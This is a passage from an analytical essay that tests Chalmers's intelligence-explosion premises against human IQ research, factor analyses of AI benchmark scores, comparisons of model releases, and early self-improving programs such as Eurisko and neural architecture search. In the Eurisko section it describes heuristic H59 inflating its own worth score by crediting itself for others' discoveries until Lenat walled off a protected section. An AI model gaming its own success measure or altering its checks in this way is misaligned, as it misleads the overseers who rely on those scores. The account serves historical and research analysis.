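where K is the level that each ability would reach alone and m is the strength of the help. If m is 0.2 and the two values of K are independent and vary equally, the abilities end up with a correlation of about 0.38. Raising K₁ by 10 points raises the first ability by 10.4 and the second by 2.1. The prediction for machines is that skills will go together if they develop together and each helps with learning the other, but not if engineers add each one separately. Chalmers's weaker version of his argument,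 in which G and H amplify each other, resembles this model with m at 1 or above, where neither ability would level off. Human abilities do level off.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, keeps Thomson's idea of overlap, but in it some processes are used far more widely than others. Almost every test requires attention and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), as well as processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. A specific strength can't make up for a failure of attention, so someone whose attention is sufficient for only half the problems on a test can't score above 50 per cent, even with a perfect vocabulary. A machine with ample working memory wouldn't have this bottleneck, so its abilities could vary independently. In a machine that did have it, removing it would raise many abilities at once, but only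 until something else limited each one.

These accounts fit human scores about equally well but have different implications for machines, so which one is correct matters more to Chalmers's premise than the size of the general factor.

### Correlation and tracking

Even a high correlation allows many exceptions. Spearman made this point himself, after noticing that the best musician in the school was far from the best pupil. Of a correlation he wrote: "so far from excluding deviations, it proclaims them". If two tests have a correlation of r and their scores follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions), then the chance that the higher scorer on one is also the higher scorer on the other is

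1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The table gives this figure for random pairs of people. It also shows what happens when one person is far ahead on the first test. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) of 15, so a gap of two standard deviations is like the gap between IQs of 85 and 115, and a gap of four is like that between 70 and 130.

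| Correlation | Same person ahead on both, random pairs | Ahead by 2 standard deviations on the first | Ahead by 4 on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 67% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 92% | 99.7% |

A correlation of 0.5 raises accuracy from the 50 per cent expected by chance to about 67 per cent, a third of the way to certainty. Strict tracking allows no exceptions and requires a ratio scale, which IQ is not.

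Chalmers needs only loose tracking between G and H, under which a high enough level of G guarantees any given level of H. The last column seems to support this, because large gaps on one test nearly always carry over to the other. A bell curve never gives a guarantee, however, since some people with a very high score on one test could still have a very low score on the other. A defender could reasonably settle for near certainty, but that depends on extending a straight line beyond the range of human scores, where it has no support.

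The tests also don't measure the capacities in H. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that tests of general ability correlate at 0.51 with job performance. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that such estimates relied on too large a statistical correction, and lowered the figure to 0.31. If we compare pairs of workers, the one with the higher score is the better worker in about 67 per cent of pairs at a correlation of 0.51, and in about 60 per cent at 0.31. So even among people, the correlation between test scores and useful work is considerably weaker than the correlations in Spearman's table.

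### Whether raising one ability raises another

All these correlations compare different people at one time, but Chalmers's premise requires H to rise as G rises from one generation of machines to the next. A correlation across people may not hold when one person changes. For example, fast typists generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more.

Experiments show that training can improve performance on one task without improving it on a similar one. Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported in 1980 that a student who practised for more than 230 hours increased the number of random digits he could repeat from 7 to 79. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat about six. He had learned to group digits into running times and similar patterns, which didn't help with letters.

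The best-known claim of broad transfer comes from a 2008 study by Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues, which found that practising a demanding memory task called dual n-back improved performance on reasoning puzzles. In dual n-back, people watch a series of positions while listening to a series of letters, and must notice when either matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Thomas Redick and colleagues repeated the training in 2013 with 20 sessions and added a group that practised a different task. People got better at what they practised but did not improve on the intelligence tests. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme combined 87 publications on memory training. They found improvement on similar memory tasks, but no convincing improvement in reasoning when the comparison group had also received some training.

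Schooling does better at raising test scores, but perhaps not by raising general ability. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took other tests at about 70. After adjusting for scores at 11, people with more education scored higher at 70. The best-fitting model linked education directly to particular skills, not to general ability.

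The largest natural experiment is the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores through the twentieth century. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 2015 and estimated the rise at 2.8 points a decade. If the general factor had risen, scores on all the tests should have risen roughly in proportion to their loadings on it, but they didn't. James Flynn calculated that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points, more than one and a half standard deviations, on Similarities, a test that asks what two things have in common, but only about 2 points on Arithmetic. The gains differed this much even though, within any one generation, children who do well on either test tend to do well on the other.

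Other analyses support this conclusion. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found in 2013 that gains tended to be smaller on tests with higher loadings on the general factor, with a correlation of −0.38. This method is disputable because a cluster of related tests can produce the same pattern even if the general factor is not involved. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues applied a stricter method to five data sets in 2004. They concluded that the tests had not measured the same abilities in the same way in both generations, so a rise in general ability could not fully explain the gains.

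None of this proves that a machine's abilities would rise separately, since AI designers, unlike teachers, can redesign the learner. Changes to the brain itself sometimes do affect many abilities together, as when severe iodine deficiency early in life impairs them. This shows that damage to something all the abilities need can lower them all, but it is weak evidence that an improvement would raise them all, because more of what they need may not help once there is enough.

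### Weaker correlations at high ability

The premise extends the human pattern upward, so it matters whether the pattern weakens at higher levels of ability. In 1989, Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel grouped people by ability and found that correlations between tests were roughly twice as high in the lowest group as in the highest. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. It concerns how strongly abilities correlate, whereas the diminishing returns that threaten the proportionality thesis concern how much each improvement adds.

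If the correlation between two tests fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the same person would score higher on both tests in about 60 per cent of pairs of people, down from 70 per cent. A plausible reason for such a fall is that a general weakness holds back every ability, while people without one differ in their particular strengths. Process overlap theory predicts this pattern.

A 2017 meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling supported the general pattern, but the cause of the pattern is still in doubt. Aja Murray and colleagues argued in 2013 that the shape of the score distributions can produce it. If a test is too easy for the most able people, many of them get nearly full marks. Their scores then hardly differ, so their scores on it correlate less with their scores on other tests, even if their abilities are as closely related as anyone else's.

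Spearman suspected a different limit in 1904. He found that correlations rose with practice at a task, but thought advanced specialised training might reverse this. He also thought correlations among university students were weak partly because students concentrate on the subjects they need. Shalizi likewise notes that positive correlations appear most reliably when researchers exclude people with special training in what a test measures. That exclusion would rule out most AI systems, since they are trained intensively for the tasks their developers care about.

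However, higher ability keeps its practical value even among very able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed Americans who scored in the top 1 per cent in mathematical ability before they were 13. Those in the top quarter of this group later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. This helps the defender if H is scientific work, though even these people are within the human range.

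### Other animals

Finding a general factor in animals with different brains would make the pattern look less peculiar to humans. According to The Psychologist, g seems to explain differences in mental performance in other mammals, from primates to mice. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding a platform in water and telling odours apart. One factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance.

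The wider evidence is weaker. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of 0.185. At that level, if two animals are compared on two tasks, the one that does better on the first also does better on the second about 56 per cent of the time. Animal experiments are often small and noisy, which lowers correlations, so the true correlation may be higher.

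Comparisons between species are closer to what Chalmers needs, because species differ in how their brains are built. In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species by counting reports of tool use, social learning, deception and other behaviour, adjusting for how much research each species had received. One factor accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance. This is probably the most favourable animal evidence for the correlation premise. But primates inherited their brains from common ancestors, and all have to find food, avoid predators and live among others. Outside that group, exceptional abilities can be much narrower. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides thousands of seeds and finds many of them months later, but it does not match a chimpanzee at most other tasks.

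### How far the human data carry over to machines

Correlations between human abilities would apply most directly to brain emulations, which might be the only type of system that Chalmers's argument needs. Suppose that a laboratory had emulations of 100 different people and kept the best programmer. It could expect that emulation to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average at programming. If programming and scientific ability correlated at 0.5, it could also expect the emulation to be about 1.25 standard deviations above average at science, even though no one had selected for scientific ability.

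But this method only finds the best of the existing variation. To go further, the laboratory would have to modify the emulation. The relevant evidence is then about changes within a person, where gains in one ability have mostly failed to spread to others. For machines unlike brains, even the selection argument needs evidence that their abilities vary together. Human testing also provides almost no evidence about H′, the capacity to create systems that have H, because people don't design the minds of their children.

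Overall, the human data weakly support the correlation premise. They justify looking for a general factor in AI systems, but not assuming one. The support is somewhat stronger where G and H plausibly share components, as programming and mathematical proof share step-by-step reasoning. It is much weaker where H is persuading voters or being happy, because no one has shown that these share components with G.

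## Evidence from AI benchmark scores

Human test scores support the correlation premise only weakly, but researchers can also test AI systems directly. Since 2023 they have analyzed language models' scores across benchmarks with methods like those Spearman used on schoolboys' results across school subjects.

### How large the common factor is

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, one of the first attempts to find common factors in benchmark scores, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one. They called these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The factors related differently to a model's size and to whether it had had instruction tuning (training to follow requests). Burnell and colleagues warn that a change that improves one ability might impair another.

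Later analyses mostly found one dominant factor. The best-known is by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024). According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), they thought the factor reflected achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of an ability to handle unfamiliar problems. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of base models, which have not yet had instruction tuning. The first component was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in Danish, with one component accounting for 75 per cent of the variance across eight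 sets of tasks.

Three analyses use newer or larger collections of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) takes its data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses a public leaderboard of open models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for almost 70 per cent of the variance, though up to three factors were larger than random data would produce.

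| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Bayesian and conventional factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with a structure chosen in advance | One general factor, about 66% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis with no structure chosen in advance | One factor, 75% of variance |
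| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | One large component, 90% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis with no structure chosen in advance | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the variance they explain |

Most of these figures are higher than both the 40 to 60 per cent that Krakauer gives as typical for people and Shalizi's estimate of about a third. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure for models in 2025, based on the data behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The analysis included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five nearest neighbours in the data. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it.

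The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, but it was easy to interpret. Models that scored high on it were good at working through long tasks on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. This pattern seems to result from what Anthropic chose to work on, so the first component might also come from developers' choices.

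### What else could produce the factor

The simplest alternative explanation for the correlations is that models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, so a sample that includes both will show high correlations even if the abilities have nothing else in common. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data. To correct for it, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. With this trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive. So the factor is not just progress over time, though 19 models are too few to say much more.

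Krakauer also argues that the factor is breaking up as models specialise, which would matter greatly for the correlation premise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among the four released from September 2024 on. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm the change.

He also reports that once the general factor is removed, the remaining correlations average −0.24. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems, because when five benchmarks have almost equal weights on a factor, each model's remaining scores must sum to nearly zero, and the average correlation will be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with difficult science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic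 with writing code (0.53), but arithmetic and science were now negatively correlated (−0.80).

Size is another possible explanation for the correlation between scores. Larger models generally do better on every benchmark, as do models trained with more computation. Kearns tested this on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) and correlated only the errors in those predictions, which lowered the average to 0.48. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model that does better on one task also does better on another in about 73 per cent of pairs, or 67 per cent after accounting for size.

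Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale seems too strong, since 0.48 is still a substantial correlation. The main evidence for this conclusion is that the dominant factor disappears from a statistical model that includes size, leaving two large factors with 41 and 36 per cent of the explained variance. But that model also converts the scores to a logistic scale. With the conversion alone, the two largest factors have 41 and 37 per cent, so the conversion seems to have split the factor, and including size made almost no difference.

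The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data. Ruan and colleagues used total training computation instead and found that, within each family of models, their general component rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computation. This is good evidence that one cause can raise many abilities together, but that cause is computation, whereas G is supposed to be the ability to design. If a better designer gets more out of the same chips, these data don't guarantee that the gain will be equally broad.

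Shared training data could have a similar effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If the same collection covers chemistry and law, a model that learns more from it improves at both, even if knowing chemistry doesn't help with law. Many of the 4,395 models in Kearns's sample are modified copies of a few base models, so the sample provides much less independent evidence than 4,395 separately trained models would.

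The choice of tests matters too. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so the categories make surprisingly little difference. Ability may be general, or many benchmarks may measure the same thing, which is the explanation *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* favors. Kearns notes that Ilić and Gignac took most of their tests from a single multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU. On the other hand, random measurement error usually lowers correlations, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes more than 4,000 models, reports a substantial amount of it in leaderboard scores. Even perfect measurement wouldn't help with capacities that benchmarks rarely cover, such as making the world peaceful, which is one of Chalmers's examples of H and isn't tested by any standard set of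 questions.

Finally, developers may work on everything at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. That spending isn't decisive either, because training on specialised data might also improve other abilities.

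Chalmers's argument can survive in the contingent world in a different form. An AI that became very good at building AI systems would not automatically be good at biology. It could still train a successor that was, since in that world the work is laborious but possible. G would then track H′ instead of H, and someone would have to want a system that is good at biology.

### Successive versions of one model

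All these analyses compare many models, most of which are unrelated, so they have the same limitation as comparisons between people: they don't show that H rises along a single line of successors. Suppose three laboratories have models that score as follows, and each then releases a new version:

| Laboratory | Old model: coding | Old model: science | New model: coding | New model: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
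| A | 40 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 85 | 75 |

Coding and science scores have a correlation of 1 across the old models, and again across the new ones. Yet in all three laboratories, science scores fell as coding scores rose. The correlation comes from differences between the laboratories, perhaps in funding, so it does not show what happens when one of them improves its coding.

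OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's new flagship model, reports results for Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 33 tests and indices of ability. Astra does better on all 33, which range from coding and mathematics to health advice and filling in forms on a computer. The size of the gain varies widely. Astra scored 60.3 per cent against Sol's 59.9 on a life-science test, but 64.6 against 22.4 on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work on a computer.

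OpenAI chose the tests, however, and a company has reason to choose ones on which its new product does well. The same table compares two versions of a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, on 16 tests and indices. The newer version does better on ten, worse on five and the same on one. Three of the five falls are on coding tests, although its score on another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, rose from 44.5 to 55.8 per cent. Most of the falls are under three points, so they may not mean much. But they do suggest that the lack of falls among OpenAI's own models is partly due to its choice of tests.

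Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside evaluator, puts Astra six points ahead of Sol on its overall index but finds that it got worse in some respects. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol, which on the usual Elo formula means Sol would win about 56 per cent of direct comparisons. This test is closer than most to measuring a capacity people care about, and the score fell while general ability and most coding scores rose. Astra took 24 turns per task where Sol took 45, so the drop may reflect less work per task rather than less ability. The direction of a small difference can also depend on who runs the test. On the coding test DeepSWE, Artificial Analysis reports a fall from 72 per cent for Sol to 68 for Astra, whereas OpenAI reports a rise from 72.7 to 74.1.

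*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on OpenAI's internal test of long professional projects, and 9 points higher on Terminal-Bench Science. But OpenAI says it trained the model to make clearer slides, spreadsheets and documents. If H rises because a developer trains for it, we can't conclude that G caused the rise. People also directed the development of all these models, so their scores are at most evidence about the correlation premise, not about self-amplification.

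A developer could separate the two causes by improving a model's programming ability while holding the training data for everything else fixed, then testing its other abilities. A release announcement can't replace this experiment because developers change many things between versions.

### A reversal between Astra and Fable

The two companies' models provide a clear case in which the order of G differs from the order of H. According to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, Astra set a record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which put it above Claude Fable 5.1. But in OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0. The exam has about 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects, so luck is unlikely to explain the 7.8-point gap. Differences in the tools or settings could explain some of it.

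If we take the index as G and the exam as H, Astra has more G and less H than Fable 5.1, so strict tracking does not hold across all systems. This comparison doesn't require ratios, which the index can't supply. The reversal also appears if we take G from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is closer to programming ability and on which Astra scores 57.9 per cent to Fable 5.1's 55.8.

General indices also disagree on whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is better, so the choice of index can determine their order. OpenAI's table includes version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, on which Fable leads by 65.7 to 61.2. On a later version, both models score 53.

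None of this refutes the correlation premise as Chalmers states it, because he asks only for loose tracking (enough G guarantees any given level of H), and only within one type of system. If the level of H is 60 per cent on the exam, Astra's score shows that its own level of G is not enough. A higher level might be. Fable also isn't one of Astra's ancestors or descendants, so a defender can take OpenAI's successive models as the relevant type and ignore Fable. (The table has no exam score for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't tell us whether H rose from Sol to Astra.)

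This makes the premise hard to test, because whatever a model fails at, a defender can say that G isn't high enough yet. The premise becomes testable only if the defender commits in advance to a type of system, a level of G and the level of H that this level of G is supposed to guarantee. For example, Astra's scores would have refuted a prediction, made in August 2026, that any OpenAI model with a higher index score than Sol would score at least 60 per cent on the exam with tools.

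### Whether training in mathematics and code carries over

Training experiments are better evidence than correlations, because the researchers decide which ability to improve and can see what happens to the others. They are most relevant to programming, Chalmers's example of G, and to mathematics, which probably uses some of the same step-by-step reasoning.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measures carry-over with a "Transferability Index", which is positive if a model that has improved at mathematics has also improved in another domain, and negative if it has got worse there. Some models trained in mathematics scored positive and others negative. To find out why, the researchers trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by different methods. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, often damaged its other abilities. Reinforcement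 learning, in which the model produces its own solutions and is rewarded for correct answers, generally preserved or improved them.

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compares five ways of training and reaches a compatible result. Its tests outside mathematics include GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LogiQA (logic problems). Further pretraining on mathematical text helped somewhat, while imitating short worked answers helped little and often did harm. The largest improvements came from long worked solutions and from reinforcement learning. A plausible explanation is that these two methods teach broadly useful habits, such as checking a step or trying another approach, while short answers mainly teach the form of a mathematics answer.

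So an increase in mathematical ability can raise or lower other abilities, depending on how the model is trained. This fits Chalmers's weaker version of the premise, since the chain might consist only of models trained by methods whose gains carry over. But we can't infer H from G alone, because two models with the same mathematics score may have been trained differently. Both studies also mostly tested other kinds of reasoning with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about whether mathematics would help with persuading people or running a company.

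The clearest experiment on code is *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), in which Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained models with and without code in their initial training data. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2 per cent. Coding performance rose 12-fold. If programming is G, this is evidence that some of H rises with it, even on tasks that don't involve programs. But the rise in H was very small compared with the rise in G. It may also have come from reading code rather than from being able to write it, in which case a model that became a better programmer some other way might not reason any better.

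## Evidence from earlier self-improving programs

Benchmark scores can help show whether H rises with G, but finding out whether G amplifies itself requires evidence from programs whose products help to make better products. Such programs have existed since the 1970s, and none of them led to an intelligence explosion. Some rewrote their own rules of thumb, some designed neural networks, and some learned games by playing against themselves.

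### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 because his previous program, AM (Automated Mathematician), had largely stopped finding good concepts. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version". By changing and combining concepts, it arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. But after its first 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts among its products fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were inadequate for arithmetic, and AM couldn't write new ones.

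Eurisko therefore treated heuristics as one more subject to make discoveries about. As Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), describes it, every concept is a record made up of labelled slots. One slot gives the concept's worth, from 0 to 1,000, and another names its creator. The loop runs like this:

1. The program picks a topic, such as games or circuit design, and takes the top task from that topic's list.
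2. It finds the heuristics that might help with the task and runs them. They create new concepts or alter old ones.
3. It tests the results, by simulation where possible, and raises or lowers the worth of the concepts and heuristics involved.
4. It records what succeeded and how long the work took, and adds follow-up tasks to the list.

Each heuristic is also a concept, so the program can work on improving its heuristics. In one case, it followed a rule to generalise anything that had often succeeded, and began work on a heuristic called H12. It replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version passed its first relevance check more often but was no more useful, so the program deleted it. The program then generated several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, and kept one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

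In Chalmers's terms, G is the ability to discover useful concepts and heuristics, G′ is the ability to produce a version of Eurisko that is better at discovering them, and H could be skill at naval design, mathematics or chip design. Eurisko was far below human level at most things, but Chalmers allows the chain to start below human level.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known results come from Traveller, a futuristic war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game and gave the program a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the designs at random and simulated battles between fleets. It turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which guided the next alterations.

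This took 1,300 hours of computing and, by Johnson's account, some 10,000 battles. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle at the 1981 national tournament, the opponent sank 50 of them but had only one of its own 20 ships left. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, although Lenat had never played the game before.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week in advance. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been long enough for the program to find a winning design the first year. A week was enough in 1982 because many of the general heuristics from 1981 still applied. One of them recommended nearly extreme values for most design choices. The 1982 fleet was mainly fast ships with no armour, and it also won. This is the best evidence that Eurisko amplified anything,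 since its earlier discoveries made later ones quicker. But the heuristics that helped were about Traveller, and they did not make the program better at discovery in general.

After every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and said neither could have won alone. A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks that 40 per cent is probably too generous, since Lenat was promoting his software, and that Eurisko just did the tedious calculations.

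Outsiders could hardly check this while Lenat was alive. According to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, there were few eyewitnesses and Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself. The code turned up in a Stanford archive after his death, and another user has since run Eurisko with almost no changes. The commenter may be exaggerating, because Lenat didn't know the game well enough to have designed such fleets by himself. The exact split hardly matters for Chalmers's argument, because a person was choosing which heuristics survived. The system that improved from day to day was Lenat and Eurisko together, so we can't tell from the wins what Eurisko's G′ was without him.

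The program's discoveries also had little value outside the game. For example, under the 1981 rules a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat calls such finds loopholes and says little of what the program found may apply to real naval design.

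### Where Eurisko's loop broke

Lenat tried Eurisko in other domains as well. The results tended to get worse as the task got closer to improving the program itself:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Fleet design | Two tournament wins |
| Chip design | Useful new devices, about one for every 500 plausible candidates |
| Elementary mathematics | 200 interesting concepts in about 500 hours, including 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to the field |
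| Lisp, the language Eurisko was written in | Occasional improvements to its own code, but most changes were useless or caused errors |
| Eurisko's own control code | Errors every time |

Lenat blames the failures in the last row partly on Eurisko's inadequate programming ability. He compares a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, which almost any random change will upset. Getting better at designing fleets or chips did not improve that ability. Strict tracking failed because the abilities that increased were not the ones needed to build a better Eurisko.

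Even the program's measure of success was open to modification. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, soon had a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited until he worked out what it did. Whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could alter any code in the system, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally added a small protected section that they couldn't change. (Another heuristic said that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should go. It was one of the first that the program deleted.)

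H59 shows how G can appear to explode without increasing. Lenat solved this by exempting part of the program from self-improvement. But a fixed, accurate score is not always available. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), also by Yampolskiy, observes that a change usually brings gains in some respects and losses in others, so it can be hard to say whether it is an improvement.

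Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) gives the best-known explanation of Eurisko's limits. It traces both AM's success and the difficulty of discovering heuristics to how the programs represented concepts. AM defined each mathematical concept with a short piece of Lisp code and made small changes to that code. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in its two-line test for "a set whose members are all sets" produces a test for a different but equally sensible concept. Lisp is closely based on mathematics, so random changes to the code often made mathematical sense.

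Many heuristics in Lenat's program had conditions or actions more than a page long, and changing them at random nearly always made them useless. Lenat and the program gradually divided the code among dozens of slots, each with a narrow purpose, such as what to print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of change began to produce useful heuristics.

This also explains why AM stopped making discoveries. As it built concepts out of earlier concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its methods for changing them stopped working. To keep making discoveries, a program has to keep improving the language in which it describes them. Eurisko added about one new type of slot for every seven heuristics it found, but Lenat had done much of this work himself.

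*Discovery Systems* (Haase 1986), which describes an attempt to rebuild Eurisko at MIT, accepts this diagnosis but adds that the products of each cycle must be usable as inputs to the next. AM made its most important discovery, numbers, through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which replaced every element of a list with the symbol T. Any two lists of the same length then became identical, so a list of five Ts could serve as the number five. But CANONIZE worked only on a handful of simple changes to lists, so it couldn't do anything further with numbers. Haase's requirement is like Chalmers's requirement that the chain consist of systems that can create more systems of the same type.

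Both diagnoses are plausible, but nobody tested them properly at the time. In a Usenet post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because no one had run the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lenat admits that his explanation is circular, since he derived his criteria for success from the same cases he uses them to explain.

### Programs that design neural networks

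In 2016 the Google researchers Barret Zoph and Quoc Le introduced a program that designs neural networks, in "Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning". Engineers had usually chosen a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) by hand. Zoph and Le automated the choice:

1. A neural network called the controller writes a description of a new network, one design choice at a time.
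2. A computer builds this "child" network and trains it on a task, such as sorting photographs into ten classes.
3. It measures the child's accuracy on photographs held back from the training.
4. Training adjusts the controller so that the choices behind accurate children become more likely.

For the photographs, a standard set called CIFAR-10, the program tried 12,800 architectures, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The search took 28 days, according to a later paper by Zoph and colleagues. That is 22,400 processor-days, or 61 years on a single processor. The best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test photographs, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the best earlier network of a similar design. In a second experiment, the program designed a component for networks that process text. It lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from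 66.0 to 62.4 on a standard test.

The premise that failed here is that a system with more G has more G′, and it fails on both readings of G. If G is accuracy at recognising photographs, the child networks had plenty of it, but it didn't enable them to design anything. If G is skill at designing networks, only the controller had it. The controller became a better designer as the search went on, but Zoph and Le had fixed its architecture and training procedure.

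Someone could have tried using the new text component in the next controller, since the controller was itself a network of the kind the component was for. But "Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" (Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar, 2019) suggests that this might not have helped much. Li and Talwalkar chose architectures at random instead of using a trained designer. To save computing, they trained the candidates as parts of one large network, as several newer search methods did. On CIFAR-10, their networks had an average error rate of 2.85 per cent, against 2.76 for a leading method called DARTS. On the text test, random choice did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7.

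If random choice does about as well as a good designer, doubling the designer's skill can't add much. G′ would be almost the same whatever G was, which is nearly the opposite of strict tracking. People had already done most of the designing when they decided which architectures the program could choose from. The result doesn't apply directly to the original controller, which searched a different set of architectures and beat random search on the text task in Zoph and Le's own comparison.

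Improving the designer automatically would also have taken an enormous amount of computation. Testing a controller requires a whole search, which took 22,400 processor-days, while testing a network only requires training it once. A search that tried 12,800 controllers, as the original one tried 12,800 networks, would take 12,800 × 22,400 processor-days, or about 785,000 years on one processor. More efficient search methods reduce this number, but testing a designer still takes more computation than testing one of its designs. Lenat noticed this too in Eurisko, where testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to do it.

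In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google built AutoML-Zero, a system that evolves complete learning programs from basic mathematical operations rather than from a list of ready-made parts. Each program has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes predictions and one that learns from examples. The search starts with a population of empty programs. It repeatedly picks a few at random, copies the most accurate of them, randomly changes the copy and removes the oldest program from the population.

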